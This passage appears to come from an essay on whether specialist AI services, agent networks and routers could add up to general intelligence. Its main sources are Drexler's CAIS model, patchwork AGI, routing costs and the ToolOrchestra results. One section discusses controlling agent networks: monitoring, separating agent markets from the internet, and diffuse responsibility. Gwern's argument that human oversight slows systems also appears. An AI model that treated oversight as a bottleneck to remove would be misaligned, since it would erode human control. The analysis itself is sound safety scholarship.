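Drexler pictures each service as a tile that covers part of a space of possible tasks. To find the right tile, a program could compare lists of numbers, as a retriever does, and pick the service whose list points in the direction most similar to the task's:

$$\text{similarity}(t, s) = \frac{t \cdot s}{\lVert t \rVert\,\lVert s \rVert}$$

Here t is the task's list and s is the service's. Suppose the lists have only two numbers, one for reading documents and one for translating. A request to extract debts from a set of Finnish accounts might have the list (0.8, 0.6). A document parser at (1, 0) scores 0.8 and a translator at (0, 1) scores 0.6. A service for reading foreign documents at (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.96 and is therefore chosen. Real lists would have tens to thousands of numbers.

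Now suppose the accounts arrive in a format that no service can read. The task falls into a gap between tiles, and the set responds in stages:

1. It finds the nearest existing service and tries to adapt it with a little further training.
2. If that isn't enough, a service that specialises in learning from examples trains a new parser. Drexler calls this layer "a kind of backstop".
3. Behind it is a slower and more expensive layer of AI research services, which search for new network designs, training methods and data.
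4. The new parser joins the set, and the next request in that format goes straight to it.

The first request could be very expensive, and later ones would be cheap.

Searching a huge catalogue of services would be relatively easy. Drexler cites an algorithm that found the 100 nearest lists among more than ten million within milliseconds on one processor. Making similarity predict performance is harder. Drexler expects that training could achieve this, but a truly new task has no past results to train on, so routing mistakes are most likely on the tasks that the services must handle to be general. The third stage also assumes there are research services that can handle whatever the first two stages cannot.

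### Faster research without a system that rewrites itself

Many earlier accounts of superintelligence imagined a single agent that repeatedly improves its own code, getting better at doing so each time. Drexler thinks AI research could speed up in the same way without any such agent. He argues that if advances in AI can gradually automate every human task, they can gradually automate the tasks people still do in AI research.

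By 2019, programs were already searching for better network designs and training procedures. If one service discovers a method that halves the cost of training, developers can use it to retrain every other service and to train the successor to the one that made the discovery. Improvements therefore help produce further improvements, but each program is a fixed product that another program built and that people can test before releasing it.

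By Amdahl's law, any research that people still did at their old pace would limit the loop's speed. Drexler replies that basic research needs little human intervention, because its results do not act on the world directly, and that people can concentrate on guiding applications. His argument also assumes that AI can automate every human task. It shows that a self-rewriting agent is unnecessary if that is true, but gives no independent reason to believe it.

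### Patchwork AGI

Tomašev and colleagues cite Drexler as a precedent, but their components are mostly agents built on language models, none of which has general intelligence alone. An agent that lacks a skill can pass the task to one that has it, split the task up, or buy the skill in a market of agents. Their main example is a financial report much like the analyst's. If such arrangements covered enough kinds of work, they would amount to what the paper calls patchwork AGI.

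Drexler mostly describes systems that developers build on purpose. Tomašev and colleagues are more concerned with general ability that nobody planned, and they expect two things to encourage it.

Shared protocols reduce the work of connecting services. The Model Context Protocol standardizes how models connect to tools and data, and the Agent2Agent protocol standardizes messages between agents. If 50 agents each needed a custom connection to each of 200 tools, developers would have to write 10,000 connections. With one standard, each agent and each tool needs only one adapter, for a total of 250.

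Price could also favor a network of specialists. Tomašev and colleagues argue that frontier models, the most capable available, cost too much for the vast majority of tasks, so businesses choose cheaper models that are good enough. This leaves room for many specialists and for routers that choose among them. Even if frontier models became much cheaper, specialists might still be slightly cheaper.

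The network stays sparse while agents are difficult to put to work, but it could become dense very quickly if standards make using them nearly effortless. People could also be part of the network. Tomašev and colleagues would still count it as patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if people did only narrow or physical jobs and the agents set the objectives and coordinated the work.

### How anyone would know

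Tomašev and colleagues propose a test for whether patchwork AGI has arrived. The network must routinely solve tasks that none of its members can solve alone, across enough cognitive domains to count as generally intelligent. They suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete, how often new collaborations produce new abilities, and whether the network forms stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information.

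The first half of the test is easy to pass. AlphaGeometry's two components together would pass it, although they only do geometry. Whether a network counts as generally intelligent therefore depends mostly on how many domains it covers, and Tomašev and colleagues do not say how many are enough. The test also needs a fixed limit on resources such as time, because an agent that fails a task in an hour might finish it in a week.

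Another problem is that the test measures a gap between the network and its members. Suppose the best member solves 60% of the tasks in every domain and the network solves 80%. If a new model then solves the same 80% alone, the gap disappears, even though the network is no less capable. By this standard, steady improvement in single models could keep patchwork AGI from ever arriving.

General intelligence might also emerge from a network without anyone noticing. A company that trains a single general model can test it before release, but a network has no release date. Its skills may build up gradually as agents join, and each company may see only the tasks that pass through its own systems. Those skills could also jump suddenly if a better coordinator got far more out of existing agents, without anyone training a new model that would prompt tests.

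### General agents first, groups afterwards

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system more capable than large organisations of people. It discusses four ways to get there from artificial general intelligence (AGI): more computing power and data, new methods, AI that speeds up AI research, and groups of agents. The agents are already general before they join a group, so general intelligence comes before the network instead of arising from it.

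| Proposal | Components | Where generality comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Drexler | Services with bounded tasks | The set, because some services develop others |
| Tomašev and colleagues | Agents below general level | Delegation across the network |
| Genewein and colleagues | Agents that are already general | Each agent; the group adds ability beyond it |

Genewein and colleagues think groups of AI agents could have advantages over human organisations. Agents can exchange information very quickly, and an AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee, which would reduce the need for layers of management. But fast communication doesn't ensure that a group uses what its members know. In Anthropic's test, groups whose members each had only some of the facts did worse than one agent that had all of them.

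They also observe that human groups gain from working in parallel and from the diversity that specialisation brings, but leave open how much a group of identical models can gain. The team experiments suggest that it is much easier to get parallel work than diversity from copies of the same model.

If single agents become general before networks do, joining them may produce something superhuman, but general intelligence won't have come from joining them. Tomašev and colleagues based their case for the assembly view partly on the limits of single models in 2025, when most could not complete software tasks that take people three hours. OpenAI's research system now handles some that would take people days. But Genewein and colleagues report fairly broad agreement that today's methods are not sufficient for AGI, and that continual learning is one of the things missing. Developers might build that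 into a model or supply it through other components, so it isn't settled whether single agents or networks will become general first.

### Barnett's objection

Drexler's report appeared just before general language models changed how developers make AI systems. In 2023, Matthew Barnett argued that the report had given readers the wrong idea of the economics of AI development. He had taken it to predict that companies would train a model from scratch for each task, starting with the tasks that were cheapest to automate. Companies instead train one large general model and adapt it to many tasks at little extra cost.

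Barnett illustrates the difference with invented prices. If automating each task costs $1 trillion, ten tasks cost $10 trillion, and automation spreads slowly from one task to the next. If a general model costs $999 billion and each adaptation costs $1 billion, the first task still costs $1 trillion, but all ten cost only $1.009 trillion. Very little gets automated until someone pays for the general model, after which many tasks can be automated quickly. Few companies can afford that first payment, so Barnett expects a handful to supply the models that everyone else builds on.

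Drexler reviewed his report the same year and accepted much of this. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but acknowledged that language models provide many services with one technology. He also granted that they considerably weaken his claim that a single general system would be more complicated to build than a set of services. But he maintained that general models make specialisation easier, because developers can turn one into a translator or a coding assistant with further training or a suitable prompt. On this reading, there would still be specialised services, but most would be built from the same general model.

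Barnett agrees that some specialisation will remain, since a large general model costs more to run. A company that needs only translation will want to shrink its model as far as it can, while one that wants an AI chief executive may want as general a model as possible.

Drexler's report describes his comprehensive AI services (CAIS) model as compatible with strong centralisation, so the dominance of a few companies does not refute it. In *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, an online discussion of Barnett's argument, one participant recalls Drexler saying that all the services could fit on one floor of DeepMind's building.

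Another participant objects that copies of one model have the same memories and largely the same values, so a million of them may be closer to one system than to an economy of separate services. Barnett answered that GPT-4 was a bounded service that did not coordinate with other copies of itself to pursue long-term goals, and that general workers can still have specialised jobs, as human assistants do. The point about coordination is now out of date, because copies have begun to coordinate in large numbers. A thousand agents did so to reproduce the Fermat proof, though they were working on a bounded job that people had set. Barnett's comparison with human workers still holds.

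Drexler's later essays still emphasise structure. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he describes intelligence as "a resource, not an entity" and expects people to steer very capable systems through structured workflows. In *Orchestrating Intelligence*, he observes that some models now direct specialised agents, and concludes that being a generalist is itself becoming a specialised role. This lets the theory include general models but makes it harder to test, because if a general model counts as one more specialist, the success of general models is no longer evidence against a network of specialists.

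### Would a single agent win?

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, raises a different objection in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Gwern mainly argues against a proposal to limit AI to tools that give people information and leave all actions to them. The objection also applies to Drexler's model wherever a service has to wait for a person or another program to decide what to do next.

Gwern argues on economic grounds that people slow the system down. If a human overseer accounts for half the time a trading system takes to reach a decision, improving the program can at most double the system's speed. Eventually the overseer may also cause more errors than they catch. Gwern writes that in chess contests between teams that combined people and computers, human judgement at first helped the teams, but from around 2007 human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong move, increasingly decided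 games.

The second argument is that choosing actions makes a system more intelligent. An agent can decide which data to learn from, how long to think about a problem and when to look something up. Gwern adds that an agent can always behave like a tool by taking no action, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. This holds only if the agent has enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help.

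Recent practice supports Gwern on the value of agents:

- OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reports that agents produced 64% of the output tokens that business customers used in Codex and ChatGPT as of June 2026. The share of tasks is probably lower, because agents use more tokens per task.
- Genewein and colleagues report that the later stages of training, which often consist of reinforcement learning tasks, have begun to match or overtake the initial training on text in their use of computation.

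Neither fact shows that a single agent is better than a network. Drexler counts agents with bounded tasks among the services, and a network can contain as many as it needs. He also separates fast tactical decisions, which people may have good reason to hand over to AI, from strategic ones. In strategic decisions, he argues, quality matters more than speed and leaders will want to keep their authority. This answer is reasonable for a company planning its next factory but weaker where rivals compete on speed, and Drexler accepts that such pressure can favour AI control.

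Whether a single integrated agent outperforms a network seems to depend on the task. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, a single agent did better than a coordinated team at planning in a game but worse at financial analysis. An economy includes both kinds of work, so these results give no general reason to expect either a single agent or a network to do all of it.

### Are specialists cheaper?

Prices differ widely between models. According to Forkast's *Chinese AI models now capture up to 46%*, a million input tokens cost $0.14 with DeepSeek V4 Flash and $5.00 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, about 36 times as much. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for hundreds of models, Chinese models have processed at least 30% of business tokens every week since early February 2026. However, DeepSeek's model is a general language model, so its success shows that customers want cheap models but not that they want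 specialized ones.

A low price per token can also mislead. Suppose a company sends each task to a small model first and passes it to a large one if the small one fails. If an attempt costs c with the small model and C with the large one, and the small model fails a fraction f of the time, the average cost per task is:

$$c + fC$$

Trying a small model first and using a large one only when the small one fails is cheaper than always using the large model if f < 1 − c/C, where f is the small model's failure rate and c and C are the small and large models' costs per task. Suppose the large model costs $1 per task. The small one costs a tenth as much per token but needs three times as many tokens, so it costs $0.30 per task. If it fails 40% of the time, the average cost is $0.70, a saving of 30%. If it fails 80% of the time, the average is $1.10, which is more than using the large model from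 the start. The calculation assumes that a checker notices every failure.

These numbers are invented, but companies report savings of a similar size. Goldman (2026) reports in *Why every company wants an AI model router right now* that routers can cut the cost of running models by up to 30% in some cases. A co-founder of OpenRouter told her that many tasks are already "intelligence-saturated", meaning that a smarter model would do them no better. But the head of Not Diamond, another routing company, said that most businesses still use the most powerful model for everything, and that a badly chosen small model can cost more because it takes longer. Both companies sell routing, so they have an interest in describing current practice as wasteful.

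Businesses mix models. EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality* reports that 81% of surveyed chief information officers were using or testing at least three model families, up from 68% a year earlier. Their spending is much more concentrated, with OpenAI receiving about 56% of it in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, a survey by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

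TechRadar's *What AI usage is really telling us about enterprise adoption* gives figures from one service that routes requests to different models. Open models, whose weights can be downloaded, handled 29% of its tokens but accounted for less than 4% of the spending, which implies that they cost at most about a tenth as much per token as the other models. Frontier models still did most of the more valuable reasoning work. SemiAnalysis' *Tokenbudgeting our conversations* finds that spending is growing strongly on both frontier and open models, so cheap models do not seem to be simply displacing expensive ones.

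A company can have good reasons besides price to keep several models, even when one of them could do all the work. Goldman reports that restrictions on access to Anthropic's Fable model made customers reconsider their dependence on one supplier. Axios' *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs* (2026) quotes an architect at the software company Palantir who wants businesses to have the option of using models specific to them alongside commercial ones.

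Falling prices could weaken the case for specialists. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by a factor of 5 to 13 a year. Suppose a specialist costs $100,000 to build and $0.01 per task to run, while a general model costs $0.10 per task. The specialist pays for itself after about 1.1 million tasks. If both per-task prices fall tenfold, the specialist is still ten times cheaper to run, but it now needs about 11 million tasks to pay for itself. A specialist may keep a small price advantage, as Tomašev and colleagues say, but that matters only if the savings cover the cost of building and maintaining it.

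Growing use can offset falling prices. The Next Web (2026) reports that business AI bills tripled even as token prices collapsed, because agents use so many more tokens. If a company's use grows as fast as prices fall, its total saving from a specialist stays the same. Specialists therefore make most sense for tasks that change little and that a company repeats very many times.

Current evidence supports the patchwork hypothesis's claims about routing better than its claims about specialists. Companies increasingly send work to different models, but most of those models are general and differ mainly in price, quality and supplier. The services may be narrow, as Drexler predicted, even if the models behind them are general.

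### Who can inspect a network, and who is responsible for it?

Drexler infers that a set of services should be easier to control than one opaque agent. Developers can test each component separately, limit its information, memory and computing power, and have independently built systems look for faults in its work. He does not claim that this solves the problem. The same services could help someone build a dangerous general agent and could make people with bad intentions more powerful.

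Independent checks are less useful if most services are built from a few general models. A service and its checker can then inherit the same flaw, just as language models in a vote often choose the same wrong answer. But similarity also helps, according to Tomašev and colleagues, because copies of one model are less likely to work at cross purposes. Making agents more alike may therefore help them cooperate but make them worse at catching each other's mistakes.

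Tomašev and colleagues worry more about responsibility. Most safety methods rely on a developer who can test a system, correct it and decide whether to release it. In a network, agents from several companies may each contribute a harmless step to a harmful result, which makes it hard to say who should have prevented it, a difficulty they call a "problem of many hands". They propose keeping markets of agents separate from the open internet and financial systems, with humans checking what crosses the boundary. They also propose safeguards for individual agents, monitoring of the whole network, and regulation.

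## Would an assembly of specialists be generally intelligent?

A network with a specialist for every kind of work that people do today would score well on a checklist of those kinds of work, but researchers disagree about whether it would be intelligent. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue in *Large Language Models and Emergence* that a collection of separate abilities is not intelligence, however large it is. Kilov (2026) replies in *Emergence is Overrated* that human intelligence is mostly such a collection.

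### More with less

Krakauer and colleagues distinguish capability from intelligence. A calculator is capable because engineers have built efficient methods for many kinds of arithmetic into it, but it can't draw an analogy between two of its methods or modify one to do a new job.

In their view, intelligence does "more with less" by solving a wide range of problems with a few compact ideas. They write that a gifted mathematician is "clearly not just a vast assemblage of diverse calculators". Their main example of a compact idea is the inverse square law. A planet's gravity is a quarter as strong at twice the distance, and the same rule applies to electric forces and to the loudness of a sound. Someone who has learned it for gravity can reuse it for sound with very little change.

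A compact idea leaves out detail but still predicts what will happen. For example, an engineer can use water's pressure and volume to predict how it flows through a pipe, without tracking molecules. Krakauer and colleagues look for such descriptions inside a system, so high test scores alone wouldn't persuade them that a language model or an assembly is intelligent.

They also emphasise how fast people learn from instruction. In one line of research they cite, monkeys and people learned two sets of pairings between arbitrary symbols. Both could learn them by trial and error, and similar patterns of activity formed in their brains. People who were given a verbal explanation formed the pattern within minutes, while monkeys needed long training.

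### How narrow is human expertise?

Kilov's first piece of evidence is that people are often bad at analogy. In a 1980 study, the psychologists Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak had participants read about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along different roads. They then asked the participants how to destroy a stomach tumour with radiation without harming the healthy tissue around it. The answer is to use the same strategy and aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions.

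| Experiment | Told to use the story? | Solved the problem |
|---|---|---|
| I | Yes | 100% |
| II | Yes | 76%, including partial solutions |
| IV | No | 20% (3 of 15) |
| V | No | 35–43% |

Experts also seem to rely on familiar patterns. Chess experts remember positions from real games far better than beginners do, but most of this advantage disappears when the pieces are placed at random. In a study of surgeons, only earlier experience with a keyhole surgery simulator predicted their scores on it; years of practice and the number of keyhole operations they had done did not. Radiologists are no better than other people at finding Wally in a crowded picture. Expert bridge players have more trouble than weaker ones when the rules change.

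Kilov concludes that experts look flexible because they have met so many cases and handle each with its own routine. He argues that if people count as intelligent despite this, so should an "archipelago of experts", a system of perhaps millions of specialised modules with few connections between them.

His evidence supports the claim that finished skills are narrow, but it doesn't show that the ability to acquire skills is narrow too. The radiation study suggests that it isn't. Between 76% and 100% of the people who got a single sentence of advice used the analogy, so most of those who missed it could presumably have used it with the same advice. A chess engine and a translation program would gain nothing from that sentence. The surgeons' scores also depended on practice with the simulator, which suggests that they could learn to use it even though their operating skills did not transfer.

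Kilov's argument gives good reason not to reject a system merely because its skills are separate. But people can keep adding specialties throughout their lives. A neurologist who is poor at diagnosing heart disease can retrain, and an accountant can learn to drive in a few dozen hours. Kilov's archipelago of specialists has no component that adds a specialist when a new kind of problem appears.

### The coordinator argument

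If an assembly is to gain new skills, something has to work out which skills it needs. This leads to an argument that an assembly can be generally intelligent only if one of its components already is:

1. A generally intelligent system can handle tasks that nobody foresaw. The online entry *general intelligence* says that it could learn domains "it had no inkling of when it was switched on", much as people worked out special relativity without being born knowing any physics.
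2. Nobody can have supplied a ready-made specialist for a task that nobody foresaw.
3. Some component must therefore split the task into pieces that existing specialists can do, or build a new specialist.
4. A component that can do this for any task is itself general.

If this is right, joining specialists moves the generality into the coordinator rather than creating it. In Drexler's model, the services that develop other services act as the coordinator. *Book Review* (2019), an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, interprets his model as still needing human researchers to turn those services' findings into something new. In that case, the generality would belong to the researchers.

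The third step matters because tasks can combine skills in many ways. With 100 basic skills, there are about 75 million different sets of five. Engineers could build a specialist for each skill but not for each set, so the range of tasks the system could handle would depend mostly on whatever combines the specialists.

The fourth step is weaker. Every task might have some component that can split it, even if no single component can split them all. One planner could handle building projects and another legal cases. Something would then have to choose between the planners, which raises the same question about how it chooses. An assembly without a general component is possible only if something simple can make the final choice. There are at least three candidates: trial and selection, a market, and a small trained coordinator.

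### Trial and selection

Evolution produced people without planning, so general intelligence can arise without a general coordinator. An assembly could similarly try combinations of specialists at random and keep those that work.

Kilov thinks human creativity works partly like this. He cites a theory called blind variation and selective retention, in which people produce many ideas without reliably knowing which are good, then develop the few that prove useful. Consistent with this, a scientist's most influential paper is equally likely to come at any point in the sequence of their papers. Some runs of success may also be luck. If 10,000 people each flip a coin 20 times, about 200 of them will get at least 15 heads. (Kilov says about ten, which understates his own point.)

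Choosing the right sequence of specialists is difficult because there are so many combinations. With 100 specialists, there are 100⁵, or ten billion, possible chains of five steps. Trying them all at one per second would take about 317 years. If a checker could detect whether each step helped as it was taken, the search would need at most 100 trials per step, or 500 in all.

A checker for trial and selection would have to recognise progress on a task that nobody foresaw. Lean can confirm that a step in a proof is valid, but not that it leads anywhere useful, and no program can determine in general whether a new business plan is getting better. Trial and selection therefore replaces a general planner with a general checker. This could still be a gain, because recognising a good answer is often easier than producing one. Without a checker, the system has to wait for results from the world,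 as evolution did.

### A market with nobody in charge

No one plans a modern economy, yet it produces things that no single person could make. *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, attributes a related view of AI to the economist Robin Hanson, who expected many companies to build special-purpose components and make them available to one another.

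Narrow programs could split up a task without a coordinator by paying one another for parts of it. Suppose a client offers $50 for a report on a Finnish company's debts. A report-writing program needs tables of figures, so it offers $20 for them. A program that makes tables works only in English, so it offers $8 for a translation, and a translation program accepts. Each program only has to identify what it needs and how much it can pay.

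This works when the programs describe their inputs and outputs in the same terms and the market already has a program for every step. If the accounts are in a format that no program can read, no program can accept the offer. In today's economy, a person might notice the unmet demand, work out what product would satisfy it and start a company to build it. A market of only narrow programs has no one to do this. It can divide the work of combining existing skills among its programs, but it needs some other way to create new skills.

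### A small trained coordinator

A coordinator might also need much less ability than the components it directs. In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a fairly small language model, Orchestrator, to choose among tools that included web search, a program for running code, models specialised in mathematics or coding, and general models such as GPT-5.

Orchestrator chooses a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next, for up to 50 turns. Another language model gives it a description of what each model is good at, based on that model's attempts at ten sample tasks. Training rewarded Orchestrator only when it solved the problem, and the reward also depended on cost, speed and the user's preferences among tools.

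The researchers used three tests. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has very hard academic questions, FRAMES has questions that need facts from several Wikipedia articles, and τ²-Bench simulates customer service. Orchestrator started out as Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, so the table includes that model too. "Basic tools" are search, running code and functions such as looking up a flight. "All tools" adds the other models.

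| System | HLE | FRAMES | τ²-Bench | Average cost (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, basic tools | 4.7 | 26.5 | 40.7 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, all tools | 30.6 | 68.9 | 72.3 | 27.6 |
| Orchestrator, all tools | 37.1 | 76.3 | 80.2 | 9.2 |
| GPT-5, basic tools | 35.1 | 74.0 | 77.7 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5, all tools | 21.2 | 57.5 | 62.3 | 17.8 |

The costs are averages for HLE and FRAMES. Orchestrator did slightly better than GPT-5 with basic tools for less than a third of the cost. A model that is good at solving problems evidently isn't always good at assigning them. GPT-5 did much worse as a coordinator than when it worked on the problems itself, mainly because it passed most of the work to the weaker GPT-5-mini.

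However, most of the improvement came from access to other models, which alone raised Qwen3-8B's score on HLE by 25.9 points. Training it to coordinate them added another 6.5. Orchestrator also mostly called general models, on average 4.6 times per problem, compared with 0.3 times for the mathematics and coding specialists.

Su and colleagues then replaced the models in the tool set with ones that Orchestrator had not used in training. The new set included Claude Opus 4.1 but not GPT-5. Orchestrator still beat every other coordinator they tried, but its scores fell to 22.0 on HLE, 73.8 on FRAMES and 48.8 on τ²-Bench. Claude Opus 4.1 on its own, with basic tools, scored 19.8, 63.5 and 46.0. With either set, Orchestrator was only two to three points ahead of a strong general model from that set on two of the three tests, and the whole system scored lower when that model was weaker.

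These results suggest that the coordinator doesn't have to be the most capable component. They don't show that a system can do without general components, because the most heavily used tools were general models and Orchestrator is a small general model. Su and colleagues did not report a test with specialists alone.

### Does the human mind have a general core?

Philosophers and psychologists have had a similar argument about people. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the philosopher Jerry Fodor proposed that perception and language depend on modules, which work quickly and automatically and have little access to a person's other knowledge. This would explain why two lines of equal length can still look unequal to someone who has just measured them. Fodor did not think modules could explain how people form beliefs or make plans, because almost anything a person knows might be relevant. News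 of a port strike, for instance, could affect a decision about when to buy a bicycle.

The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby went further, arguing that reasoning also depends on many specialised mechanisms, which evolved to solve recurring problems such as detecting cheats. This view is now known as massive modularity. Fodor objected that something must first recognise a situation as one in which cheating is possible, and that whatever does this must be less specialised than the cheat detector. His objection is essentially the coordinator argument applied to the brain. One possible reply is that simple cues activate many modules at once and the strongest response wins, as in Pandemonium.

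Others think the brain is mainly a general learning system whose parts become specialised through experience. In experiments reported in 2000, neuroscientists at MIT rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally processes sound. Cells there came to respond to lines at particular angles, and the ferrets could use the area to see, though less well than with a normal visual area. This suggests that much of an area's specialisation depends on the signals it receives. The experiments don't rule out inborn modules elsewhere, but they show how a general learning process could produce a brain's many specialised parts and so account for its range of abilities.

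Hanson and Yudkowsky had a version of this dispute about AI in late 2008, and their exchange was later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Their main subject was whether a single AI could rapidly become far more capable than everything else in the world. Hanson thought this unlikely because he expected broad ability to come from accumulated knowledge and many separate tools. Yudkowsky gave more weight to the design of the mind, and pointed to the large advantage humans have over chimpanzees. Hanson replied that this advantage was a one-time gain from the ability to accumulate culture.

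Yudkowsky also doubted that an AI could replace a human researcher in a field such as biology without being able to learn many other jobs. He compared an AI that could do only the research to a global economy that could make toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs.

Each side has found support in later systems. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero used one neural network where an earlier Go program had used two, and reached a superhuman level after three days of playing against itself, without studying any human games. MIRI counts this as evidence for Yudkowsky, though the program could only play Go. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 retrospective, points out that the most general systems, language models, depend heavily on human writing, as Hanson's view would suggest. It also credits Hanson with predicting that AI designs would converge and that developers would share improvements easily.

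Yudkowsky has since recalled arguing in the debate that people can design cars even though the brain has no "Car Design Cortex". The retrospective could not find this in the text, but the argument is good. Evolution can't have produced a brain module for designing cars, so people must either have a general ability or be able to recombine modules that evolved for other purposes. Language models don't completely fit either man's view, because one fairly simple network learned many tasks, but from knowledge that a whole civilisation had accumulated.

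### Separate abilities that look like one

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists can summarise this pattern with a single number, the general factor or *g*. A general core of intelligence could explain the pattern, but in 2006 Han van der Maas and colleagues showed that it could also arise from separate abilities that help one another to grow, an idea they called mutualism.

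Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, give the model's main equation:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = a_i x_i\left(1-\frac{x_i}{K_i}\right) + a_i\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{M_{ij}\,x_i x_j}{K_i}$$

Here x_i is a person's current level in ability i, such as vocabulary, and a_i is that ability's growth rate. K_i, which depends on genes and environment, is the level the ability would reach without help from other abilities. M_ij measures how much ability j helps ability i. The first term describes growth that slows as the ability approaches K_i, and the second adds the help from other abilities.

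Growth stops when the two terms add up to zero, which happens at:

$$x_i = K_i + \sum_{j\neq i} M_{ij}\,x_j$$

Suppose there are only two abilities, vocabulary and reasoning, and each helps the other with a strength of 0.2. Someone with limits of 10 for vocabulary and 5 for reasoning ends up at about 11.5 and 7.3. If their vocabulary limit were 15 instead, their reasoning would reach 8.3. Even if the two limits are unrelated across a population, and vary equally, the final levels have a correlation of 0.38.

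The model therefore produces a general factor without any general ability behind it. When all the abilities help one another equally, it predicts exactly the same pattern of correlations as a model with one underlying factor, so a single round of test scores can't distinguish them. Studies that follow people over time can do better:

- Kievit and colleagues (2017), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development*, studied 785 people aged 14 to 25. Those with larger vocabularies later gained more in reasoning, and the reverse was also true. Mutualism fitted the data better than the two rival theories they tested, one of which was based on *g*.
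- Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, found the same in 227 children aged 6 to 8.
- *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence*, a 2026 comment, disputes a similar finding from 160 Chinese schoolchildren.
- *Beyond Structure and Change*, also from 2026, found that the effects of abilities on one another vary with age and from person to person, so a model with fixed strengths is too simple.

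Mutualism helps the assembly view in one respect, because it means correlated test scores don't prove that people have a general core. But the abilities in the model, unlike Kilov's isolated islands, keep growing, and each one's growth depends on the others. In a fixed set of specialists, every M would be zero, so improving one would leave the rest unchanged.

In a single network trained on several subjects, positive and negative transfer correspond to positive and negative values of M. The mutualism model explains why some people score higher than others on many tests, but not how anyone handles a task unlike those they have met before.

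### An experiment that could decide

To find out whether specialists are enough, researchers could take a composite system that works well, replace every general model in it with specialists, and test it on new kinds of task. Replacing the coordinator and the tools separately would also show where the generality comes from:

| | General models as tools | Specialists as tools |
|---|---|---|
| **General coordinator** | The original system | Is a general coordinator enough? |
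| **Narrow coordinator** | Are general tools enough? | Are specialists enough? |

The narrow coordinator would be a program trained only to divide up and assign familiar kinds of task. The specialists would also have to be narrow, which rules out Qwen2.5-Math, one of the mathematics models that Orchestrator could call, because it began as a general language model. Researchers could train each specialist from scratch on one kind of task and confirm that it fails at others. All four versions should perform about equally well on familiar tasks before the test begins. Otherwise, a low score might only mean that the specialists performed poorly on the tasks they were trained for.

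People who had no part in building the systems would then write the new tasks. They might invent a board game, a tax system or a machine with unfamiliar gauges. Each version would get the same few examples and the same amount of computation and time. It could train new specialists for itself, but engineers could not help.

If the version made only of specialists matched the original on the new tasks, the assembly view would be right and the coordinator argument wrong. If both versions with a general coordinator did well and the other two failed, the generality would come from the coordinator. Su and colleagues' results suggest that general tools also matter a great deal, but their experiments changed which general models were available and never removed them all.

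The hardest part to design is how the system receives instructions. A coordinator that can understand any request in ordinary language already has very broad knowledge. Researchers could write requests in a fixed format instead, but whoever translated a new task into that format might do some of the coordinator's work. Experts similarly translated Olympiad problems into formal languages for AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2.

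The system might also fail only because it had too few specialists. Researchers could check this by repeating the test with 10, 100 and 1,000 of them. If scores on new tasks kept rising, a large enough set might be general. If those scores levelled off while scores on familiar tasks stayed high, adding more specialists of the same kind would probably not help.
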